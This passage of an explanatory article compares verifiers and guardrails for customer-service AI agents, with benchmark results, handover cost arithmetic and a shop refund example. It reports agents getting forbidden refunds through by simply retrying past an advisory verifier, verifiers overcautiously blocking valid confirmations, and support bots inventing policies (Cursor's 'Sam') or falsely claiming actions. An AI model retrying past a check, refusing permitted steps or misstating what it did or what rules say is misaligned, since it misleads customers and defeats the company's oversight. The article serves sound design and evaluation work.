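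PolicyGuard's advantage depends on reading the conversation. In a version without the checklist, the agent completed 26% of the 104 runs that required an action. It completed none of them when the researchers removed the messages between customer and agent from the verifier's input. The separate verifier also helped more than self-review. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls against the same policy and checklist, its pass^4 over all the airline tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.50. With the separate verifier, it rose to 0.58.

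The verifier still made mistakes, both blocking valid actions and allowing invalid ones. A Gemini verifier rejected a customer's confirmation, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", because it was not the single word "yes". In another conversation, it made the agent offer insurance again, with the price and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it. A Claude verifier allowed a payment because the agent claimed a gift card held enough money. The airline's software rejected the payment, which is a good reason to keep such checks in the payment system as well.

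### What the agent does after a refusal

A blocked agent may correct its call, repeat it or give up. Sankar and colleagues tested how much an explanation helps, using five Qwen models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Without a verifier, the agents made at least 33 state-changing calls that the formal rules forbade. The verifier, LeanGuard, let none of these calls through, but task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when it returned only a notice that the call had not run. When the notice also identified the broken rule and included a hint, success was 70.9%, and the remaining difference from the unguarded agents could be due to chance.

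Explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, mostly because agents repeated themselves less. Agents later met the missing requirement and properly carried out 9.1% of blocked actions, up from 5.5%. That share is still low, though the agent should never have taken many of the blocked actions. The shop's verifier should therefore return "this order arrived 20 days ago and the limit is 14; explain this to the customer" rather than "refund denied".

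Agents may also attempt fewer changes when a verifier is in place. With NOMOS, the share of an airline agent's state-changing calls that broke a formalised rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, but the number of calls also fell, from 353 to 116. The agent seems to have lost little useful work, since it completed whole tasks more reliably. In Winston and colleagues' study, a solver reduced the share of state-changing calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls, and task success rose only slightly.

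### Steps that a check on the final call misses

Suppose the shop's agent promises the refund on day 20 before it has looked up the order. When it then calls the refund tool, the verifier blocks the payment, but the customer has already read the promise. An agent can also break a rule after an approved call. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill counts as paid before telling the customer that it does. A verifier that runs before the payment can't enforce this later step.

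In telecom support, there may be no tool call to check, because the agent often only talks customers through repairs on their own phones. The agent can skip the diagnosis or give the instructions in the wrong order without proposing any state-changing tool call.

Kang and colleagues state the problem precisely in *PolicyGuide*, by the same three researchers as *PolicyGuard*. A first deviation is an action that breaks the required procedure when everything before it was correct. Let D be the set of first deviations that can occur, and let C be those for which the verifier runs before the agent acts. Even a verifier that never makes a mistake, and that the agent must obey, guarantees the procedure only if

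C = D

A verifier that checks only state-changing calls meets this condition only if every possible first deviation is a state-changing call. An early promise is a message, so the verifier would not check it.

PolicyGuide uses a second model to find the first unmet step in a graph of the policy and tell the agent how to meet it. This verifier runs before the agent answers each customer message and keeps a separate position in the graph for each of the customer's requests. A language model builds the graphs in advance, and the shop's graph has 104 nodes while the airline's has 158. Only a tool result can establish eligibility, but consent and preferences can come from the customer's messages.

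For the refund, the verifier would first have the agent confirm the customer's identity and then look up the order. Once the record shows 20 days, the graph leads to a refusal, so the agent has no reason to try the refund tool. The agent could still look up the order and promise a refund in the same turn, before the next customer message triggers the verifier again.

### PolicyGuide's results

With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, mean pass^4 over the three τ²-bench domains rose from 0.42 to 0.62:

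| Domain | Tasks | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail | 114 | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecom | 114 | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |

Telecom accounts for about 70% of the improvement in the mean, and airline for most of the rest. The retail gain is two tasks out of 114, which could easily be chance. These differences fit the policies, since more than half of the telecom rules depend on the order of steps, compared with one of the 28 retail rules. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard is also small enough to be chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the two systems tied at 0.78.

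Kang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They used all the airline tasks but only 40 each from retail and telecom, and the figures are again pass^4:

| Set-up | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| Graph in the agent's own prompt | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| Separate verifier, policy as plain text | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
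| Separate verifier with the graph | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

Giving the agent the graph without a verifier made it much worse at retail tasks and only slightly better at the others. Adding a verifier to the plain policy did not hurt performance, but most of the improvement came from combining the graph with a separate model that tracked progress through it. PolicyGuide gained six retail tasks on this set of 40 but only two on the full set of 114, so the smaller set probably exaggerates its benefit for retail.

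To test the procedure as well as the result, the researchers also wrote a list of required steps for the 40 telecom tasks and checked all 160 runs against it. Both the result and the procedure were correct in 17.5% of runs without a verifier, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuard checks only the final calls, which evidently did not improve the order of the steps.

Of PolicyGuide's 142 successful runs, 52 still broke the procedure. The agent with the graph in its own prompt succeeded in only 78 runs, but 63 of those were fully correct, a higher proportion. The graph alone may have taught the agent the right order of steps, while the verifier helped it solve many more customers' problems, sometimes with a step that broke the procedure.

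PolicyGuide failed to reach the right result in 18 telecom runs. The verifier was at fault in ten of them, where it told the agent to transfer the customer to an employee although the policy offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent said that a transfer was necessary but never made it.

### When the agent ignores the verifier

The version of PolicyGuide that produced these results advises the agent rather than strictly enforcing the policy. The software removes the first unauthorised state-changing call after each customer message and has the verifier explain what is missing. It then stops blocking such calls until the customer writes again. This avoids an endless cycle of attempts and refusals, but an agent that immediately retries a forbidden refund will succeed.

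Kang and colleagues confirmed this by forcing retries at 13 points in saved conversations. The software blocked the first unauthorised change every time and let every immediate repeat through, including all 130 calls in a test with ten repeats at each point. A repeat also went through when the verifier crashed. Real agents usually follow the advice, or the results would have been much worse, but the shop can't rely on that to limit refunds.

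The shop could add a permanent block in the refund software for orders over 14 days old. PolicyGuide would then guide the conversation, and the block would prevent a payment on day 20 even if there was a crash, the agent kept ignoring guidance, or the verifier misread the order record.

### Delay and cost

Compiled rules take very little compute to run. NOMOS decides in microseconds without calling a model. ToolGuard's guards don't call a model either, but they do their own record lookups, which Kang and colleagues estimate at about seven to ten for each airline task that requires an action.

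A model that checks only state-changing calls delays the conversation noticeably at a few points. PolicyGuard ran an average of 1.3 checks per airline conversation with GPT-5.4, and a typical approved check took 7.9 seconds. The average conversation, including the simulated customer's turns, went from 32 to 45 seconds. Based on the reported totals, each conversation cost about one cent more. Replacing the verifier with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini cut the typical check to 2.6 seconds and removed almost all of the added time, but pass^4 fell from 0.58 to 0.52.

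PolicyGuide costs far more because its verifier runs at every customer message and writes a long analysis each time. It ran 7.4 to 11.5 times per conversation and added $0.34 for retail, $0.40 for airline and $0.56 for telecom. Conversations took more than three minutes instead of 35 to 46 seconds, or 5.5 to 5.8 times as long. If the verifier caused all of the extra time, customers waited around 20 seconds longer for each checked reply, which would be awkward in a text chat and unacceptable on the phone.

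At 1,000 conversations a day, PolicyGuide would cost a shop about $340 a day and PolicyGuard about $10. The shop would gain little from the extra spending, because almost none of its rules depend on the order of steps. A telecom company would pay about $560 a day for PolicyGuide, but if its agent resembled the one in these tests, the agent would solve the same problem four times in a row about three times as often.

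## Requests that no rule covers

A verifier can only check a refund against written rules. Suppose a customer reports that a courier left a $40 parcel with a neighbour 20 days ago. The neighbour has since moved away, and the customer never received the parcel. The shop refunds orders up to 14 days after delivery, but whoever set that limit didn't consider parcels left with neighbours. The policy leaves open whether such a parcel counts as delivered, and whether the shop should pay, send another parcel or first claim the money from the courier.

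### Three agents and the missing parcel

The hand-written state machine refuses the refund. Its classifier labels the message as a refund request, the code finds a delivery date 20 days ago, and the customer gets the template about the 14-day limit. The code can't detect that the case is unusual, because every order with a delivery date fits one of its branches. On day 10 it would have paid the $40 without anyone finding out what happened to the parcel. The customer is better off if the classifier fails to label the message. A message such as "number 12 took it and now he's gone" may fit no intent, in which case the agent repeats its question once and then hands over to an employee.

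A model fine-tuned on the shop's transcripts tends to do what employees did in similar conversations. This message resembles earlier ones about late returns, which employees refused, and about lost parcels, which they replaced. If late returns are far more common in the transcripts, the model will probably refuse, but it could offer a replacement if the message were worded differently. It may also imitate employees by telling the customer that it has phoned the courier, which it can't do.

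A general model with the policy in its prompt can reason about the purpose of the time limit. It may conclude that a parcel recorded as delivered hasn't arrived if the customer never received it, and ask what the courier's delivery note shows. But it may also apply the recorded delivery date literally, or promise a refund under a lost-parcel policy that doesn't exist, and its choice may differ from one conversation to the next.

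### Whether written rules generalise better

Agents that follow rules in code do not generalise better than agents trained on examples, because the rules apply only to the facts their authors chose. Better generalisation is a common argument for knowledge-driven agents, and it is more plausible when the knowledge is text that a capable model interprets.

Since 2019, researchers have tested whether dialogue agents can handle services that were absent from their training data. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how earlier agents learned fixed lists of intents and slots, so a new booking service typically required new labelled conversations. The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) instead supplies a plain-language description of each service, and its test set includes services that are not in the training data. Models are usually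 scored on the share of turns in which they record every detail of the customer's request correctly. In the competition built on the dataset, the organisers' baseline scored 25.4% and the best of 25 teams scored 86.5%, according to *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019).

Later results separate familiar services from new ones. Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *PyTOD*, compared small models of 780 million parameters:

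| System | What developers supply for a new service | Familiar services | New services |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3ST | A description | 93.8% | 70.8% |
| SDT-Seq | A description and sample conversations | 94.1% | 78.9% |
| PyTOD | A description | 92.1% | 78.9% |

Much of PyTOD's score on new services depends on corrections to the model's output. If the model uses a name that isn't in the description, such as *hotel_name* for *place_name*, a second model chooses the closest match from a list. Another step recovers details that the first model left out. Without these corrections, the score on new services fell to 69.2%, while the score on familiar ones fell only to 90.8%.

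Patterns learned in training also interfered with the model's use of the written descriptions. In the training data, "location" always meant a city, so the model filled in cities for a messaging service that needed street addresses. Larger models should make fewer such mistakes, and about a quarter of the errors that Coca and colleagues examined were faults in the dataset's labels. Even so, the drop in performance on new services shows that a description only partly replaces training on the service.

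*AnyTOD* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to action selection. A language model tracks what has happened in the conversation, and a program written by the designer recommends the next action. The system can take on a new task without retraining, but someone must first write the program and the description.

All these tests give the model written knowledge about the new service. They show that a model can apply a new rule without new examples, but not that it can handle a request that no written rule covers.

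*PolicyBank* comes closer to the missing parcel, because its tasks depend on gaps in τ-bench's shop and airline policies. For example, the shop lets customers exchange an item for a different option of the same product, such as another colour. A customer whose chair arrived broken wants the same chair again. The written rule doesn't allow this, but the benchmark counts the exchange as correct. Success rates were much lower on such tasks:

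| Model | Policy | Original tasks | Tasks with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Airline | 66% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Airline | 62% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Retail | 82% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Retail | 87% | 47% |

When people added a written clarification for each gap, Gemini's score on the airline gaps rose from 1% to 90%.

The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. They looked for gaps in tasks that four leading models consistently failed, and they drew on known discrepancies between the benchmark's answers and its policies. There are also only 30 tasks. An agent that refuses to replace the chair is following its instructions, and some companies would prefer that. The scores therefore don't show how often models mishandle gaps in general, but they do show that a capable model may not make an exception the company would have wanted. It can usually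 apply the exception once somebody writes it down.

A verifier can make a gap in the rules worse. If the shop's agent sensibly decided to refund the missing parcel, a guard that enforces the 14-day limit would still block the payment. The shop therefore needs an employee who can override the guard.

### Four defaults

A company can decide in advance what its agent should do when no rule fits:

| Default | The agent's response to the missing parcel | Main drawback |
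|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Cites the 14-day limit | The customer may lose money that the shop owes |
| Ask | Asks whether the customer chose the neighbour as a delivery point | The answer may not settle the matter |
| Hand over | Passes the conversation to an employee | The customer waits and the shop pays for the employee's time |
| Use general principles | Reasons that customers shouldn't pay for goods they never received | Similar customers may get different decisions |

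Before using any of these defaults, the agent should search again, in case a rule exists and the first search missed it.

Asking the customer a question helps only if a missing fact would decide the case. For example, if the shop treats a neighbour chosen by the customer as a valid delivery point, the agent may only need to ask whether the customer chose that neighbour. But the customer's answer can't resolve the case if the shop has never decided who bears the loss.

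General principles work best for advice and explanations. If the agent can also pay refunds, a dishonest customer can get one just by telling a story that sounds fair, and other customers can reuse the story. The agent should refuse any action the company never wants it to take, such as changing another customer's account, however good the reason sounds.

The company should choose what the agent does by default when no rule covers a request, because the agent will act even if nobody has chosen. Meituan's agent falls back on behaviour learned from old conversations, and FlowAgent can give a general reply that its listed conditions don't restrict.

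### When to hand over

The shop can work out when a handover is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, C the cost of a wrong decision and H the cost of passing the conversation to an employee. If the agent decides by itself, the expected cost of error is pC. It should hand over when

pC > H, which is the same as p > H / C

If an error costs $40 and a handover costs $6, the handover is cheaper when the chance of error is above 6 / 40, or 15%. At a 10% chance of error, letting the agent decide costs $4 on average, which is less than the $6 handover. At 30%, it costs $12.

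The threshold H / C applies only if employees are always right. If they make the wrong decision with probability q, a handover costs H + qC on average, and the threshold becomes H / C + q. If employees are wrong 5% of the time, for example, the threshold rises from 15% to 20%.

The cost of an error also depends on whether the agent wrongly grants a refund or wrongly refuses one. A wrongful refund costs the shop $40, but a wrongful refusal may drive away a regular customer. If losing that customer would cost $120, the agent should hand the request over before refusing it whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. A $6 handover is never worthwhile for a $5 voucher, even if the agent is certain to be wrong.

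The same arithmetic shows when to ask a question first. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of being wrong about the parcel, so deciding immediately would cost $16 on average. A question costs $1 in time and goodwill. Half the time, the answer lowers the chance of error to 5%, and deciding then costs $2. Otherwise the agent hands over for $6. The average cost is

1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = $5

This is slightly cheaper than handing over immediately. If the question settled the matter only a tenth of the time, the total would be $6.60 and the agent should skip the question.

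### Poorly calibrated confidence

The rule needs a good estimate of p, which usually comes from the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. An overconfident agent keeps requests that it should hand over. If it reports 90% but is right only 70% of the time, keeping a request costs $12 on average, while handing it over costs $6. An underconfident agent wastes employees' time by handing over requests it could handle. If it reports 80% but is right 95% of the time, the shop pays $6 to avoid an average loss of $2.

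An agent can be well calibrated on average but overconfident on unusual requests, which matter most here. Suppose it reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 requests, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are unusual. It gets 95% of the familiar ones right and 45% of the unusual ones, so it is right 90% of the time overall. Because its estimated 10% chance of error is below the 15% threshold, it decides all 1,000 cases itself. But each unusual case costs $22 on average, and handing over those 100 cases would have saved the shop $1,600.

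The shop can reduce this risk by checking the agent's confidence separately on unusual requests that employees have reviewed. It can also require a handover whenever the customer disputes a fact in the order record, whatever the model's confidence. That would catch the case of the missing parcel if the software recognises the dispute. It would also send some customers who are lying or mistaken to employees, so the shop has to include them when it estimates the cost of handovers.

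### Cursor's invented policy

Confident answers can also harm a business when the agent doesn't handle money. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, were being logged out when they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that customers who asked why received an email from "Sam", which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was an AI support bot, and the policy didn't exist. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

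The story spread through Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell apologised and confirmed that customers could use Cursor on several machines. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database also lists a New York Times report that the bot had told several customers about the supposed change. The reports don't give the number of cancellations.

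A software fault that created unwanted login sessions on slow connections apparently caused the logouts, according to Truell's statement in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The company was still investigating when it apologised, so its support documents probably couldn't have explained them. Sam should have replied that it had no explanation and passed the problem to an engineer. In Moffatt's case, by contrast, Air Canada had published the correct rule and the chatbot contradicted it.

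Anysphere fixed the fault, refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI-written support emails, but kept AI as the first filter for email support. The labels warn customers to be more careful about trusting an answer, but they don't prevent the bot from inventing another policy.

The case also shows why $40 may be too low for C. A company that counts only the subscription of the person who asked leaves out everyone who reads the answer online. If an invented policy costs $1,000, a $6 handover is worthwhile at any chance of error above 0.6%. Few models can estimate their own confidence that precisely, so a company would do better to prohibit its agent from stating any policy that it can't find in an approved document.

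### Keeping an agent within its subject

Some agents are designed to detect requests outside their remit before a model generates its own answer. Foosherian, Purwins and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Pipeline-Based Conversational Agents with Large Language Models*, proposed adding GPT-4 to conventional chatbots built on intents and hand-written steps. In one trial, a bank customer interrupted a money transfer to ask where Germany is. GPT-4 answered from general knowledge, then returned to the transfer and asked the customer to confirm the details. This makes the conversation more natural, and a wrong answer about geography would do the bank little harm.

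For questions about the bank itself, they tried a stricter method. The prompt contained a few approved answers, which GPT-4 had to repeat word for word, and a phone number to give if none was suitable. GPT-4 answered all five test questions correctly, but that is a very small test. A system that is right only 55% of the time would also get all five right about once in 20 tries. The phone number is still a sensible fallback, because it gives the model something safe to say. GPT-4 could also summarise a conversation for the employee taking over, so the customer wouldn't have to start again.

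In *Utilizing Large Language Models for Focused Conversational Assistants*, Dhavalikar and Vijayan (2025) first tried to keep a bank's assistant on topic using only the prompt. When a user asked an out-of-scope question about how banking had changed since Covid, the model answered it from general knowledge. It also often treated valid requests as out of scope. When a customer reported a suspicious transaction, it tried to diagnose the problem instead of helping the customer freeze the account.

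They then put a trained classifier in front of the model. The classifier sorts messages into 19 intents, and fixed rules determine what happens next:

| Type of message | Example | Who or what writes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting or navigation | "Thank you, bye" | A fixed template |
| Routine question | "Which is the nearest branch?" | A language model |
| Sensitive request | "How can I suspend my online banking?" | The bank's own code |
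| Out of scope | "Which is the best car?" | A fixed template |

The best classifier scored 99.8% on out-of-scope messages, measured by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. However, the test messages came from the same collections as the training data, and a question about cars is easy to distinguish from one about banking. Dhavalikar and Vijayan didn't give the prompt-only assistant the same test, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

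Scope control wouldn't help with the missing parcel. The customer is asking the shop for a refund, so the classifier would correctly label the message as in scope and send it to the ordinary refund process. A company can therefore have excellent scope control and still mishandle in-scope requests that its rules don't cover.

### GRACE

GRACE limits both what the agent can ask and which facts it can use. *An Auditable Symbolic–RAG–Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration* (González and Díaz, September 2026) presents the system, which is designed for company websites that answer visitors' questions and collect details for a sale. A manager describes what the company wants to know, such as a home buyer's budget and preferred area. A language model turns the description into a prioritized list of questions, and a person approves the list.

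When a visitor sends a message, a separate component searches the company's documents and answers from them. If it finds nothing to support an answer, it must reply that the information is unavailable. GRACE then adds at most one approved question. It can reword the question to suit the conversation but must keep its meaning.

To avoid pestering visitors, GRACE scores each possible question:

U = 0.4R − 0.2B − 0.2D − 0.2P

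R is the question's relevance, B the burden on the visitor, D repetition and P privacy sensitivity. A model rates each as 0, 0.5 or 1. GRACE may ask only questions that score at least 0, and it picks the one with the highest business priority. A relevant request for a phone number might have R = 1, B = 0.5, D = 0 and P = 0.5, which gives 0.2, so GRACE may ask it. If GRACE has already asked for the number and the visitor finds the request a nuisance, B and D might both rise to 1. The score then falls to −0.1, so GRACE must drop the question. An explicit refusal also rules the question out, whatever its priority.

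González and Díaz tested GRACE on 34 scripted conversations about property and cleaning services, with 119 visitor messages. After 84.9% of the messages, GRACE had recorded exactly which goals the visitor had met. The final record was right in 94.1% of the conversations. In one error, a visitor asked for three bedrooms and a swimming pool, and GRACE marked the budget as complete. It can't reopen a completed goal, so it could no longer ask about the budget.

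These results concern record-keeping. González and Díaz didn't compare GRACE with other designs or score how often it correctly stated that information was unavailable, which matters most when no rule exists.

The shop could use this design for its missing parcel. The agent would say it has no information about parcels left with neighbours, then ask for a phone number so an employee can call. But the search would probably return the 14-day rule, because the customer's message resembles a late refund request. The answering component might treat that rule as sufficient support and refuse the request. The shop would need a separate check of whether the rule covers a parcel the customer never received.

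### Writing the missing rule

A handover can also solve the problem for later customers if the employee's decision becomes a rule. For example, the shop might decide to replace any parcel left with a neighbour the customer hadn't chosen, and claim the cost from the courier. If nobody writes that down, what the next customer gets will depend on which employee answers.

Companies also have rules that employees know but nobody has written down, so somebody has to ask about them. In τ^τ-Bench, Shi and colleagues built a simulated client that knows some unwritten rules, as well as which version of a rule is current when documents disagree.

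*PolicyBank* automates part of this work. After each test conversation, a second model reviews the agent's actions and the tester's feedback, then revises notes about when the agent may use each tool. With Gemini 3 Pro on the airline gaps, pass-or-fail feedback raised the success rate from 1% to 31%, and feedback that also explained what the agent should have done raised it to 74%. An employee who takes over a conversation should therefore record the reason for a decision as well as the outcome.

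A rule drawn from one case can be too broad. In one experiment, the airline's written policy allowed insured customers a refund if they cancelled for health or weather reasons. Feedback showed that other unforeseen reasons should count too, so the reviewing model widened the rule. The agent then cancelled a flight for a customer who wasn't entitled to the cancellation, and the reviewing model had to add a distinction between unforeseen and voluntary cancellations. The shop could write "refund parcels left with neighbours" and end up refunding customers whose neighbours had handed the parcel over the same evening. It should test the agent on that case too before releasing the new rule.
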